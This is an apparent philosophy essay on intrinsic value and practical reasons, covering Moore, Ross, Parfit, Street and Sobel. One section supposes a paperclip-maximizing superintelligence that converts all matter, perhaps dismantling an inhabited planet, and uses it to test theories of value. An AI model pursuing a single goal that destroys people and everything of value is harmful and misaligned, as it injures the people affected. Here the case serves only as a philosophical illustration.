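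Personal affection has the same elements, but its object is itself good. For Moore, loving someone consists largely in admiring her mental qualities and the looks, words and actions that express them. Those qualities consist largely in her own appreciation of beauty and of other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view of love as strangely passive. A person who loves in Moore's sense need not do anything for his friend, and if he met someone with slightly better qualities, he ought to love the newcomer more. These are serious faults in an account of love, but someone could correct them and still count affection as good in itself.

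Moore treats goods and evils asymmetrically. He thinks that pleasure by itself has little value and may have none, but that pain is a very great evil, which we have a serious duty to prevent.

### Ross's list and his pairs of worlds

W. D. Ross shared Moore's method but reached a different list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) sets it out, *The Right and the Good* (1930) recognises four intrinsic goods:

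- virtue, which is acting, or being disposed to act, from motives such as the desire to do one's duty, to produce something good, or to give pleasure to others or spare them pain;
- knowledge, and to a lesser degree correct opinion;
- pleasure;
- pleasure apportioned to virtue, which Ross calls justice.

Ross supports the list with pairs of imagined worlds that match in every good except one. To test virtue, he supposes two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one where people act from good motives and one where they act from bad ones. He thinks the virtuous world is clearly better. A hedonist will object that virtuous people usually produce more pleasure, so readers may be responding to pleasure. Ross therefore adds enough disease to the virtuous world to cancel the extra pleasure, and he still prefers it. The hedonist might reply that virtuous people are more likely to find a cure. Ross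 can stipulate that they never do, but readers may not be able to keep that stipulation in mind.

He treats the other goods the same way. For pleasure, he compares two worlds with equal virtue, one with widespread intense pleasure and the other with widespread intense pain. For knowledge, the worlds have equal virtue and pleasure, but people in one understand far more about the laws of nature. For justice, the worlds have equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain, but in one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, while in the other the reverse is true.

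Moore's isolated universes test what a thing is worth alone, while these pairs test how a change affects the value of a world. If adding virtue to a happy world makes it better, the improvement includes any value that comes from combining virtue with happiness, so it may exceed what virtue is worth alone. The two worlds in the justice pair differ only in who gets what, so any difference in value must come from the distribution.

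Ross ranks virtue highest, then knowledge, then pleasure, and says of justice only that it is worth less than virtue. He even claims that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a world with great suffering would then be better than a world with great happiness if the happy world contained one more trivial wrong. That is very hard to accept, and the pairs do not support Ross's claim, since they show at most that virtue counts for something when pleasure is equal.

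In 1930 Ross already thought that pleasure taken in cruelty is bad, and he doubted whether we have a duty to produce pleasure for ourselves. In *Foundations of Ethics* (1939) he divided the goods into two groups. Virtue and intellectual or aesthetic activity are good because they are worthy of admiration. Justice and other people's innocent pleasure are good in a different sense, namely that it is right to take satisfaction in them. Ross did not think it morally right to take satisfaction in one's own pleasure, so he concluded that a person's own pleasure is not good from her point of view. By the same reasoning, her own pain is not bad from her point of view. But a woman who learns that her illness will end in months of agony is surely right to be dismayed for her own sake, and not only for her family's.

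The revision also complicates the realist's position. In *The Nature of Goodness*, a chapter of the 1939 book, Ross discusses C. A. Campbell's view that only moral virtue is good in a fully objective sense, because all other judgements of value refer to what human beings like. If Campbell were right, an agent without human likings could dismiss most of the list as a record of human tastes. Ross concedes less than Campbell does, because on his revised view the goodness of pleasure depends on what it is *right* to take satisfaction in, and people could be wrong about that even if they all agreed.

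### Reasons that stop at a duty

Moore and Ross disagree more deeply about how goods bear on what people ought to do. Even after Moore gave up his definition of duty, he thought it self-evident that people ought to do whatever produces the most good. On his view, every justification of an act must eventually appeal to the goodness of the act itself or of something it produces.

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, argues that people don't judge promises only by how much good keeping them would do. A man who keeps a promise because he thinks he ought to is thinking more about the past than about the future. Ross supposes that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for B, to whom the man has promised nothing, and that all other effects are equal. If duty depended only on the total good, the man would have to break the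 promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thinks only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

The obvious reply is that the other effects are never equal, because keeping promises strengthens a useful system of trust and breaking them weakens it. Ross answers with some algebra. Let *x* be the good done to the system by keeping this promise and *y* the harm done by breaking it. Suppose that breaking it would benefit B by 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z* units, where *z* is as small as one likes. The totals are then

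keeping the promise: 1,000 + *x*

breaking the promise: (1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*) − *y* = 1,000 + *x* + *z*.

Breaking the promise is still better by *z*, but Ross denies that such a small advantage would free anyone from a promise. He also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Whether the man who made the promise keeps it cannot affect anyone's trust in promises, but Ross thinks he is still bound by it.

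Ross thinks other duties can outweigh a promise. A man on his way to meet a friend for some trivial purpose should break the appointment if doing so lets him help the victims of a serious accident. Keeping the promise is what Ross calls a prima facie duty, meaning that it would be the man's duty if nothing else of moral importance counted against it. Ross's other prima facie duties include making up for past wrongs, returning favours, doing good and not injuring people. What someone ought to do depends on how all these duties balance in each case, and Ross offers no formula for weighing them.

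So some chains of reasons end in a duty rather than in a good to be produced. If a woman says she is returning a book because she promised to, Ross can accept that as a complete justification. Moore can still ask what good keeping the promise will do. He would probably advise her to return the book anyway, since he recommends following generally useful rules even when breaking one looks better, but he thinks the promise matters because of what keeping such promises leads to.

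W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who defended Moore's side, attacked Ross's account with cases in which a promise seems to lose its force once keeping it would do no good. Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin, but Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Ross answers that both men understood the promise to lapse in that case. Pickard-Cambridge's side can reply that they understood it that way because a new string would be useless. Ross has a better case, in which a dying man entrusts his property to someone who promises to pass it on to a third person, who knows nothing about it. A fourth person could use the property better, and nobody would ever find out if the promise were broken. Ross thinks it would be outrageous to give the property to the fourth person, and most people will probably agree.

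Some of Moore's successors tried to accommodate this judgement by adding promise-keeping to the list of goods. Ross could reply that only states of mind and relations between them have value, but he did little to defend that restriction. A stronger reply would be that if kept promises were just good things to produce, a person ought to break her own promise whenever doing so would lead two strangers to keep equally important ones. Most people think a person has a stronger duty to keep her own promises than to get others to keep theirs.

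### What the imagined worlds can establish

The isolation test works best on things that make sense alone, such as a pain. It would miss any value that Lincoln's pen gets from its history, because imagining the pen alone in an empty universe removes that history. Affection and knowledge also require something beyond one mind's inner state, such as a friend or a fact, so Moore's method can handle them only if he isolates the whole relationship or the mind together with what it knows.

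It is harder to tell whether the test reveals value or only familiarity. Moore's goods suited his admirers in the Bloomsbury Group of writers and artists well. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who belonged to the group, recalled that these goods were timeless states of contemplation, unconnected with action or achievement. A shipbuilder or a politician might have imagined the same empty universes and noticed at once that achievement was missing. Stipulating that a thing has no further effects does not remove any habit the reader has of valuing it for its effects. People who have spent their lives learning that kindness leads to happiness may go on preferring the kind world after Ross has told them that it is no happier.

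This suspicion is weaker for agony than for most other items. The judgement that a universe containing only a creature in agony is bad does not seem to depend on class, education or taste in art. It may still depend on being human, and human readers cannot find out whether it does by consulting their own reactions again.

Then there is the disagreement between the two philosophers who used the method most carefully:

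| | Moore, 1903 | Ross, 1930 | Ross, 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | As such, valuable only as a means | The highest good | Worthy of admiration |
| Knowledge | Little or no value alone | Second to virtue | Intellectual activity is worthy of admiration |
| Pleasure | Little or no value alone | The lowest good, and only if innocent | Other people's innocent pleasure is a worthy object of satisfaction |
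| Enjoyment of beauty | One of the two greatest goods | A blend of pleasure and insight | Aesthetic activity is worthy of admiration |
| Personal affection | One of the two greatest goods | A blend of virtue, knowledge and pleasure | Not a separate item |

Some of this disagreement is about where a good thing's value comes from. In 1930 Ross thought that mutual love is good and that it is made up of virtue, knowledge and pleasure. Moore agreed that love is good but attributed most of its value to the combination and very little to the ingredients. Two people could agree on how good a friendship is and disagree about how to divide that value among its parts.

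Ross and Moore disagree about virtue. Ross puts it above everything else, while Moore defines the virtues as traits that produce good results. At most one of them can be right, and their method gives them no way to settle it except to consider the imagined worlds again. Moore accepts this limit for hedonism too, saying in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* that he could do nothing to prove it untrue and could only make its meaning as clear as possible. Ross is reassured that people who disagree about what is good at least share the conviction that some things are worthy of approval, but they could all be mistaken. The lists cannot show whether anyone can be justified in trusting such judgements, which is a question about knowledge. They do suggest that a realist should be more confident that agony is bad, or that friendship is good, than in any complete ranking.

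### A universe full of paperclips

Suppose that a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns all the matter it can reach, including itself, into paperclips. The isolation test now applies almost literally. In *The Ideal* Moore holds that a purely material existence, by itself, can have little or no value. Even where he allowed that unseen things could have value, it was only for their beauty, and few people would find much beauty in a universe of bent wire. Ross would give the paperclips no value at all, because no mind is left. Making more of them would not help. Worthless parts can in principle form a valuable whole, but neither philosopher gives a reason to think a heap of paperclips is one.

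The lists lead to different conclusions if the machine survives, is conscious, and admires its paperclips for ever. Its belief that they exist is true and its emotion may be intense, but Moore thinks that admiring what is not beautiful has no value beyond the emotion alone, and is usually a considerable evil. In 1930 Ross could give some value to the machine's pleasure, if it was innocent and deserved, and to its grasp of physics, since he prized knowledge of general principles. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he ranked knowledge above pleasure only where it partly fulfils a desire for knowledge, and this machine wants physics only for the sake of paperclips. A hedonist would have to say that this could be the best possible universe if it contained enough pleasure.

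Where the machine got its materials also matters. If it took apart an inhabited planet, it destroyed all the affection, knowledge and virtue there. On Ross's view it also injured people, and if the duty not to injure others applies to machines, that counts against its action separately from any loss in the total good. If it used only lifeless planets, Ross would say that nothing of value was lost. Moore, at least when he was arguing with Sidgwick, would have counted the loss of beautiful mountains as bad, because he held that beauty is good even if no one sees it.

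## Parfit's argument that desires need reasons from their objects

Derek Parfit began by asking what gives people reasons to want things, whereas Moore and Ross began by asking which things are good. His answer can be stated almost without the word "good". In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), he holds that if one ordeal would be more painful than another, that fact alone gives a person a reason to prefer the less painful one, whatever she wants. He acknowledges that most people who write about rationality prefer desire-based theories, which trace all practical reasons to the agent's desires. He argued against these theories again, at greater length, in *On What Matters* (2011).

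On the simplest desire-based theory, a person has a reason to do something if it might help to fulfil one of her present desires. On a more careful version, she has a reason if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. On value-based theories, reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. In Parfit's own value-based theory, no reasons come from desires.

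On Parfit's view, a woman who wants tea has a reason to put the kettle on because she would enjoy the tea, not because she wants it. He argues that desire-based and object-based theories usually recommend the same acts, since what people want is mostly worth having, getting it usually pleases them, and failing to get it may distress or distract them. The theories disagree more about how strong a reason is, because a strong desire may be for something hardly worth having. They disagree most about whether people have reasons for their desires at all.

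What a person has reason to do can also differ from what it is rational for her to do, because reasons depend on the facts and rationality depends on what she believes the facts to be. A man who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, he even has a reason not to.

### The buck-passing view

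Moore holds that an ordeal's painfulness makes it bad, and that this badness, a further non-natural property, gives people a reason to avoid it. Parfit is inclined toward what T. M. Scanlon called the buck-passing view, on which the painfulness gives the reason directly. Calling the ordeal bad then means only that it has some feature that gives people such a reason.

The view is easiest to accept for things that are good as means. A doctor prefers one drug to another because it is safe and effective, and saying that it is also good would not add a third reason. Moore was puzzled that a complete description of a thing could leave out its goodness. If intrinsic goodness works the same way as the drug's, this is no longer odd, because a description that lists all the features that give people reasons leaves out nothing about what the thing is like.

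For Parfit, the regress of ends stops at a truth about reasons, for example that the painfulness of an ordeal counts in favour of avoiding it. Such truths are about as mysterious as Moore's truths about goodness. Parfit thinks that nobody can define the concept of a reason in other terms, since "counts in favour of" only means "is a reason for", and he holds that truths about reasons are non-natural. Like Moore, he accepts something non-natural, but he locates it in the relation between facts and attitudes.

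Parfit's version is more flexible than Moore's. A father's reasons to care about a feverish child can depend partly on the fact that the child is his. People can also have reason to respect something without promoting it, as when someone stays loyal to a dead friend, and this leaves room for duties like those on Ross's list. But Parfit's version makes it less clear whether a good thing gives everyone reasons to respond to it. *On What Matters*, as quoted in Smith's *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, defines a good thing as one whose nature would in certain situations give "us or others" strong reasons to respond to it positively.

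Smith also argues that the definition is circular. He adopts Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason for an attitude is evidence that the attitude is correct, and he takes a desire to be correct when its object is desirable. A reason to desire something is then a reason to believe that it is desirable. But if "desirable" means "such that there is reason to desire it", this becomes a reason to believe that there is a reason to believe that there is a reason, and so on, without ever specifying what is believed. The problem arises only if we accept Thomson's proposal, and Parfit has good grounds to reject it. A nurse's warning is evidence that a patient should avoid an operation, but the patient's reason for wanting to avoid it is that it will hurt.

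### The cell that desire-based theories leave empty

Parfit sorts reasons for having a desire in two ways. Object-given reasons come from facts about the thing we want, and state-given reasons come from facts about our state of wanting it. Reasons of either kind can be intrinsic or instrumental. Suppose that a friend is suffering and we want her suffering to end. On a value-based theory we might have all four kinds of reason to want this:

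| | Intrinsic | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given | The end of her suffering would be good in itself | It would let her enjoy life again |
| State-given | Our wanting it would be good in itself | Our sympathy would comfort her |

State-given reasons are peculiar. A prisoner who knows that his captors will torture him tomorrow would have a better night if he wanted to be tortured, because he could look forward to it. Parfit thinks it could therefore be rational for the prisoner to give himself this desire, if he knew how. The desire itself would still be irrational, because nothing about torture makes it worth wanting.

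A desire-based theory has to fill in the table differently:

| | Intrinsic | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given | (empty) | We want her to enjoy life again, and the end of her suffering would have that effect |
| State-given | We want to have sympathetic desires | We want her to be comforted, and our sympathy would comfort her |

On desire-based theories, what someone's suffering is like can never give us a reason to want it to end for its own sake. Any reason to want her suffering to end must come from a desire. It can't come from that very desire, because wanting something is not a reason to want it. If it were, every whim would justify itself. So the reason must come from a different desire. But if we want her suffering to end because we want her to enjoy life again, our reason is instrumental. If we want it to end because we want to be sympathetic people, our reason concerns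 our own state of mind.

Parfit also doubts that wanting to have a desire gives us a reason to have it. Wanting to have a sympathetic desire is at best a reason to try to acquire one, and even that reason would depend on a desire we have no reason to have. That leaves desire-based theories with only instrumental reasons.

### The regress argument

In Parfit's example of a chain of desires, someone wants medical treatment to recover, wants to recover in order to finish a great work of art, and wants to finish it in order to win posthumous fame. The chain ends there if he wants fame for its own sake, but continues if he wants it only to confound his critics or increase his heirs' income.

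Parfit denies that all such chains end in pleasure. Someone may enjoy the thought of posthumous fame, but, as Joseph Butler argued in the eighteenth century, he probably enjoys it because he already wants the fame. Pleasure can also be a means to something else. Parfit describes a power-hungry businessman who never does anything because he enjoys it, but who is lying in the sun one afternoon. When someone asks him why, he says "Enjoyment". This is baffling until he explains that his doctor has warned him that he must learn to relax or lose his health, and with it his chance of more wealth and power.

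Parfit then uses such chains against desire-based theories:

1. Every instrumental reason depends on some other reason. We have a reason to want a means only if we have a reason to want what it leads to.
2. That other reason may also be instrumental, but the chain has to end somewhere.
3. So it must end in at least one intrinsic object-given reason, and the instrumental reasons get all their force from there.
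4. On desire-based theories there are no intrinsic object-given reasons. The chain ends in an intrinsic desire, which we can have no reason to have.
5. A desire that we have no reason to have cannot give us reasons.
6. So on desire-based theories nothing in the chain gives us a reason, and these theories are "built on sand".

Value-based theories can also leave an agent without reasons. They differ on whether fame is worth having, and if it isn't, the artist has no reason to get treatment for the sake of fame. He may still have a reason to get it because illness is unpleasant, or because his work is worth finishing whether or not anyone remembers him. In each case, his reason depends on something at the end of the chain being worth wanting.

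Parfit thinks Hume forgot his own theory when he ended his chain about exercise and pain with something "desirable on its own account". Parfit says Hume should have written "desired", because a desirable thing is one whose features give us reasons to want it, and Hume denied that there are such reasons. The correction is a little unfair, because Parfit's quotation stops just before Hume brings in human sentiment to explain what makes things desirable, though Parfit would say this explanation describes only what people desire.

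The argument depends mostly on step 5. A desire theorist will accept that people have no reasons for their most basic desires but will say that these desires give reasons anyway. Parfit supports step 5 mainly with examples in which a basic desire seems to give no reason.

### Agony tomorrow

Suppose a woman can avoid an hour of mild pain now by accepting an hour of agony tomorrow, and she prefers the agony. On a value-based theory, the difference between mild pain and agony gives her a strong reason not to choose the agony. On a desire-based theory, that difference alone gives her no reason, because it is not a fact about what she now wants.

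According to Parfit, these theories count only the desires she has now, or would have now if she had thought about the facts, so it doesn't matter that tomorrow she will want very badly for the agony to stop. He imagines a smoker who does not care about her more distant future and would still not care after informed deliberation. If she gets lung cancer, the disease will frustrate many strong desires, but she has none of those desires yet. Parfit thinks that anyone who says these future desires give her a reason to stop smoking today has already adopted a value-based theory.

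Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, examines the version of this argument in a late draft of *On What Matters*. Parfit there calls desire-based theories "subjective" and considers his Agony Argument decisive against them. Its first premise is that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony. Its second is that subjective theories cannot account for this, because someone might know that agony was coming and, even after ideal deliberation, have no desire to avoid it.

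Nobody could be in agony without strongly wanting it to stop, but the argument requires only that such a person lack the desire to avoid it beforehand. People who believe in hell have sometimes done very little to avoid it. Sobel quotes Henry Sidgwick's description of a future pain as "foreseen but not fore felt", and he agrees with Parfit that even picturing the pain very vividly might not make some possible agents want to avoid it.

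Critics of subjectivism used to argue that it could not explain why everyone has a reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accepted this and said that some people have no such reason. Sobel points out that it is much harder to say that some people have no reason to avoid future agony.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's most famous example is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. In the original wording, quoted in *examples of irrational desires* (2007), the man always prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs. He knows that Tuesday's agony will be just as painful and his own, and he regards the days of the week as a mere convention.

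The example causes trouble for theories on which a desire is rational as long as it is consistent. Suppose that on Monday the man ranks future pains by the number

*w* × *p*,

where *p* is the intensity of the pain and *w* is 0 if the pain comes on a Tuesday and 1 if it comes on any other day. An agony of intensity 100 tomorrow scores 0 and a headache of intensity 1 on Wednesday scores 1, so he chooses the agony. Because he gives every pain a single number, his preferences on Monday form a perfectly consistent ranking.

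Parfit also rejects other tests of whether a desire is rational. Richard Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy. Parfit replies that if someone went on preferring agony after calm reflection on the facts, this would suggest that he was incurably insane. Many writers require a rational desire to depend on true or rational beliefs, but Parfit thinks the reverse is often true. The man's preference for agony on a Tuesday would make sense only if he had an irrational belief, such as that agony on Tuesdays was somehow unreal. In Parfit's view, the preference is irrational because of its object. The fact that an ordeal would be much more painful is a strong reason not to prefer it, and the fact that it would come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

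Nearly everyone has a milder form of this problem, because they care more about the near future. Parfit allows that distance in time might be some reason to care less about a pain. But a delay of one day could not plausibly outweigh the difference between mild pain and agony, so he thinks the woman who chooses agony tomorrow over mild pain today is also irrational, though less so than the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

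A subjectivist may say that the man draws an arbitrary line. Michael Smith has argued this, claiming that the man's desires are less coherent and unified than those of someone who cares about every day alike. In the draft that Sobel discusses, Parfit answers that we cannot call a distinction arbitrary without deciding which differences matter. Nobody thinks it arbitrary to care less about a faint pain than about a severe one, because the difference in severity gives us a reason to care less. To say that a difference in date gives us no such reason is also to make a claim about object-given reasons. This reply is strong because we cannot apply a rule to treat like cases alike until we know which cases are alike.

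### Street's defence of the eccentric

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man. Street suggests that the case seems decisive only because people have not imagined it in enough detail. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), her argument gives two ways to fill in the missing detail.

In the first, which matches Parfit's original wording, the man's attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he happily books an excruciating operation for Tuesday to spare himself a milder pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. His earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if someone else took over his body once a week. This makes the case harder to judge, because our shock may come from seeing the Monday self inflict agony on someone who objects to it.

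In the second, the man is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Street calls him Indy and imagines that a strange evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle, so that every Tuesday he feels detached from pain, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. Because he does not really suffer on those days, his preference no longer looks crazy.

The critic replies that Indy is not the man Parfit described. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one morning that he no longer minded pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So he responds to a real difference in how his pains feel, whereas Parfit's man knows there is no difference. To separate Indy from Parfit's man, the critic offers Indy a choice. In the first option, a machine makes him believe next Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that his detachment does not set in, and then makes him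 suffer intensely that day. In the second, he suffers moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses the second option, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the first, he looks as irrational as Parfit thought.

This answers Street's description of Indy but not her wider view. She could accept that an agent who chose the first option would be very strange but deny that he was making a mistake. She holds that what matters to an agent ultimately depends on what that agent values, so a perfectly coherent eccentric has gone wrong only by other people's standards. Her critic can only reply that the choice still seems irrational, and the people to whom it seems so all care about their own Tuesdays. But the man is not completely unlike them. He hates agony when he is in it, knows that he will hate it, and has nothing to weigh against it except the name of the day. Most people will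 be more confident that he is making a mistake than they are in any theory that implies he isn't.

### How subjectivists can account for agony

Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony and argues that subjectivists can explain it. He begins with Parfit's view, in the draft, that having a sensation one dislikes is bad, but a painful sensation is not bad in itself. Parfit also holds that people have no reason to dislike the sensation. So Parfit's best example of a reason depends on an attitude that nobody has any reason to have.

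Parfit answers that dislikes are not desires. He argues that a person can dislike only what she is feeling now, though she can want things in the future, and that a desire can be fulfilled while a dislike cannot. Sobel replies that these points show only that dislikes differ from some desires, such as the desire not to be in pain next week, and that dislikes may still be desires of another kind. To find out which of two tastes a person likes more, we would have to ask which she prefers for how it tastes. Even if likes and dislikes are not desires, they are attitudes for or against something, and subjectivists have always thought that reasons come from such attitudes.

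Subjectivists can therefore explain why a person in agony has a reason to end it. To explain why she has a reason the day before to prevent it, Sobel adds his Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. The smoker and the man who doesn't care about suffering on future Tuesdays then both have reasons to change their plans, because each will later have a reason to avoid the suffering.

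Parfit believes that a subjectivist cannot use the principle that what will matter to you later gives you reasons now. In his view, subjective theories can require people to deliberate in certain ways, but they cannot require anyone to care about a particular thing, and the man in his example does not care about next Tuesday. Sobel thinks the principle is no more objectionable than a rule that people should take the means to their ends, because it does not tell anyone what to care about in the first place. If Parfit still refuses to call the result subjectivism, Sobel advises subjectivists to give up the label and keep the view, because on that view all reasons ultimately come from attitudes that nobody has a reason to have.

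Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, divides the subjectivists who have tried to answer Parfit into two camps. One camp, which includes Shemmer, counts only current desires as fundamental sources of reasons, and the other counts future desires as well. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, describes the Agony Argument as a threat to versions of subjectivism that rely on present desires. It does seem to be a serious problem for those versions, but a theory that counts a person's desires over her whole life can agree with Parfit about the smoker, the agony and the Tuesdays.

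Thomas Nagel suggested that any good argument for counting a person's future concerns might equally be an argument for counting everyone's. Sobel replies that people last through time, so tomorrow's concerns belong to the same agent and a stranger's do not. This explains why one might count only concerns from the person's own life, but it gives the man who is indifferent to his future Tuesdays no further reason to care about a future that he already knows is his.

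Smith tries to reach the same result without a special principle. He argues that a fully rational mind must be coherent, and that coherence requires certain desires, including a strong desire not to interfere with anyone's ability to form beliefs for good reasons and to fulfil desires. Agony wrecks these abilities, so every fully rational agent would want to avoid it in order to preserve them. On Smith's theory, what a fully rational and informed agent would want is desirable. Parfit had objected that subjectivists may appeal only to procedures of deliberation, and so cannot require anyone to want to avoid agony. Smith answers that subjectivists need not assume this requirement if they can derive it.

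If the derivation works, it meets Parfit's objection, but it gives the wrong explanation of why agony is bad. A general anaesthetic also stops a patient from reasoning and from doing what she wants, usually more completely than pain does. If agony were bad only because it impaired these abilities, a patient would have no reason to prefer an hour under anaesthetic to an hour of agony, yet she clearly has a very strong one.

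### Can a desire without a reason give reasons?

The regress argument now depends on step 5, the claim that a desire we have no reason to have cannot give us reasons. One could defend this step by holding that nothing can give reasons unless there is a reason for it. Sobel points out that Parfit cannot use this defense, because Parfit thinks that likings and dislikes give reasons although we have no reason to have them. The principle would also start another endless regress.

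A better defence distinguishes attitudes that can have reasons from those that cannot. Scanlon, whom Smith quotes, describes a class of attitudes that an ideally rational person would form when she judged that there was enough reason for them, and lose when she judged that there was not. Hope, fear and desire belong to this class, but feeling dizzy does not, and Parfit could say that disliking a sensation is like dizziness in this respect. Nobody can fault a man for hating the taste of liquorice, so his dislike can give him a reason to avoid it without having a reason of its own. Someone who wants posthumous fame, by contrast, can ask whether it is worth wanting, and if it is not, his desire lacks a support that it could have had. Similarly, nobody needs a reason for what he sees, but a belief that someone holds for no reason cannot justify much.

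This is the best case for step 5, but it is not a proof. Followers of Hume deny that we can have reasons for basic desires, so they think a desire for fame is no more open to criticism than a dislike of liquorice. They can agree that if an attitude is of a kind that reasons can support, it gives no reasons when it lacks that support, but deny that basic desires are of that kind. To show that they are wrong, Parfit has to go back to his examples.

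A critic can also use the regress argument against Parfit. His theory doesn't explain further why the painfulness of an ordeal is a reason to avoid it. If a value-based theory may stop at an unexplained truth, it seems unfair to object when a desire-based theory stops at an unexplained desire.

The comparison is not quite right, though, because a desire for fame and the painfulness of an ordeal are both psychological facts. Each theory needs a further truth that connects the fact with a reason. For Parfit, this truth is that an ordeal's painfulness counts in favour of avoiding it, and for the subjectivist it is that a person's wanting something counts in favour of getting it. Sobel accepts this, saying that the subjectivist's own principle does not have to be based on anyone's desires. Both theories therefore end in a normative truth that neither explains, so ending there is no objection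 to either. The regress argument cannot decide between them, because it only shows which truth each theory needs.

Agony is a less useful example than Parfit hoped for deciding which of the two truths is more believable, because a subjectivist who counts future dislikes can agree with him about it. Desires that bring no enjoyment are a better test. Suppose Rawls's man who counts blades of grass gets nothing out of it and would feel no frustration if he stopped. On Sobel's view, he has a reason to count if he would still want to when accurately informed about what counting is like. Parfit has to say that the man has no reason at all, and most people will probably side with Parfit. Matters of taste favour the subjectivist, at least at first. Sobel thinks a person who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla has a reason to choose it because she prefers it. Parfit can answer that her reason is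 that she will enjoy it more, but Sobel replies that enjoyment is itself a kind of favouring.

The theories also differ about other people's pain. On Parfit's view, a stranger's agony can give someone a reason to want it to end even if she does not care about the stranger and never will. A subjectivist who adopts the Reasons Transfer Principle can say that her own future pain gives her a reason now, because she will dislike it when it comes. But she will never have the stranger's dislike of his agony, so on this view his agony gives her no reason unless something else she cares about is at stake. The same would be true of a superintelligence that cared only about counting sand. Most people feel sure that an indifferent bystander has a reason to stop a stranger's agony, but they are even surer that they have a reason to avoid their own, and many subjectivists are willing to deny that the bystander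 has one.

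## How ultimate ends could be known, and by what kinds of mind

Parfit's disputes with his critics often ended with an appeal to what seems true about an example. He relied on readers to see that the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays was ignoring a reason, and Moore and Ross relied on similar judgements about imaginary worlds. Philosophers call such judgements intuitions. If nobody has grounds for trusting them, the realist's regress of ends stops at unjustified claims.

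### What "known by intuition" means

When philosophers say that people know by intuition that agony is bad, they mean that people can be justified in believing it without inferring it from their other beliefs. In everyday speech, by contrast, an intuition is a hunch. The philosophical claim does not imply that the belief is certain, inborn or obvious, or that people have a special faculty for detecting value.

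Moore claims the least about how ultimate ends are known. In the preface to *Principia Ethica*, he says that when he calls propositions about what is good in itself "intuitions", he means only that nobody can prove them, and implies nothing about how people come to know them or where the beliefs originate. He adds that people can accept a false proposition in any of the ways they can recognise a true one, so a strong feeling of seeing the truth doesn't guarantee that they are right. Moore therefore avoids the charge of inventing a mysterious faculty, but he has little to say to someone who asks why his verdict on an unseen beautiful world is knowledge rather than opinion.

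Ross holds that the principles of prima facie duty are self-evident in the way mathematical axioms are, but that people see their truth only once they have reached "sufficient mental maturity" and given them enough attention. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must always make four. Similarly, someone sees that it is prima facie right to keep one particular promise, then another, and eventually that keeping promises as such is prima facie right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this process intuitive induction. It differs from concluding that all swans are white after seeing many white swans, because the child ends up understanding why there can be no exceptions.

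Ross claims much less certainty for verdicts about particular acts, because he has no formula for weighing duties against each other and because almost any act helps or harms people the agent will never hear of. He compares reaching such a verdict to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others. Someone may therefore know that having made a promise counts in favor of keeping it, without ever being certain that she ought to keep a particular promise.

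Ross held that we would have no justification for trusting our reason in mathematics and distrusting it in ethics. But experience can expose a mistake in arithmetic. Someone who believes that two and two make five will run out of matches sooner than he expects. If he also sees nothing wrong with breaking promises, he may lose his friends, but that isn't evidence that he is mistaken, because he would lose them whether or not they were right about promises. Parts of advanced mathematics are also far removed from this kind of test, but mathematicians can usually settle a dispute with a proof from shared axioms, and moral philosophers seldom can.

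Robert Audi, a more recent defender of Ross's approach, holds that a proposition is self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it. Someone can have this justification and still hesitate. For example, most people need a moment to see that if nobody had ever had a sibling, nobody would ever have had a first cousin. Audi also allows that a self-evident proposition may have a proof, although nobody needs the proof to be justified in believing the proposition.

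The dissertation *Moral Knowledge Without Justification?* (2014) argues that accounts like Audi's do not make a convincing case for moral knowledge of this kind. The example of the cousins suggests one reason for doubt. Someone who hesitates over it stops once he works out what a cousin is. But an egoist who denies that other people's pain matters may already know exactly what pain is and what other people are. Anyone who calls the egoist's understanding inadequate needs some test of understanding besides whether he gives the right answer.

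In *Responses*, Parfit groups truths about reasons with truths of logic and mathematics and truths about what is possible. He thinks none of these are empirical and none require strange objects to exist. He says mathematicians need not fear that arithmetic is false because there are no numbers. Much earlier, in *Reasons and Motivation*, Parfit (1997) warned that we should not expect to know normative truths in the way we know the world around us. On this view, people learn that agony is worth avoiding by thinking about what agony is like, much as they learn through reflection that a valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion.

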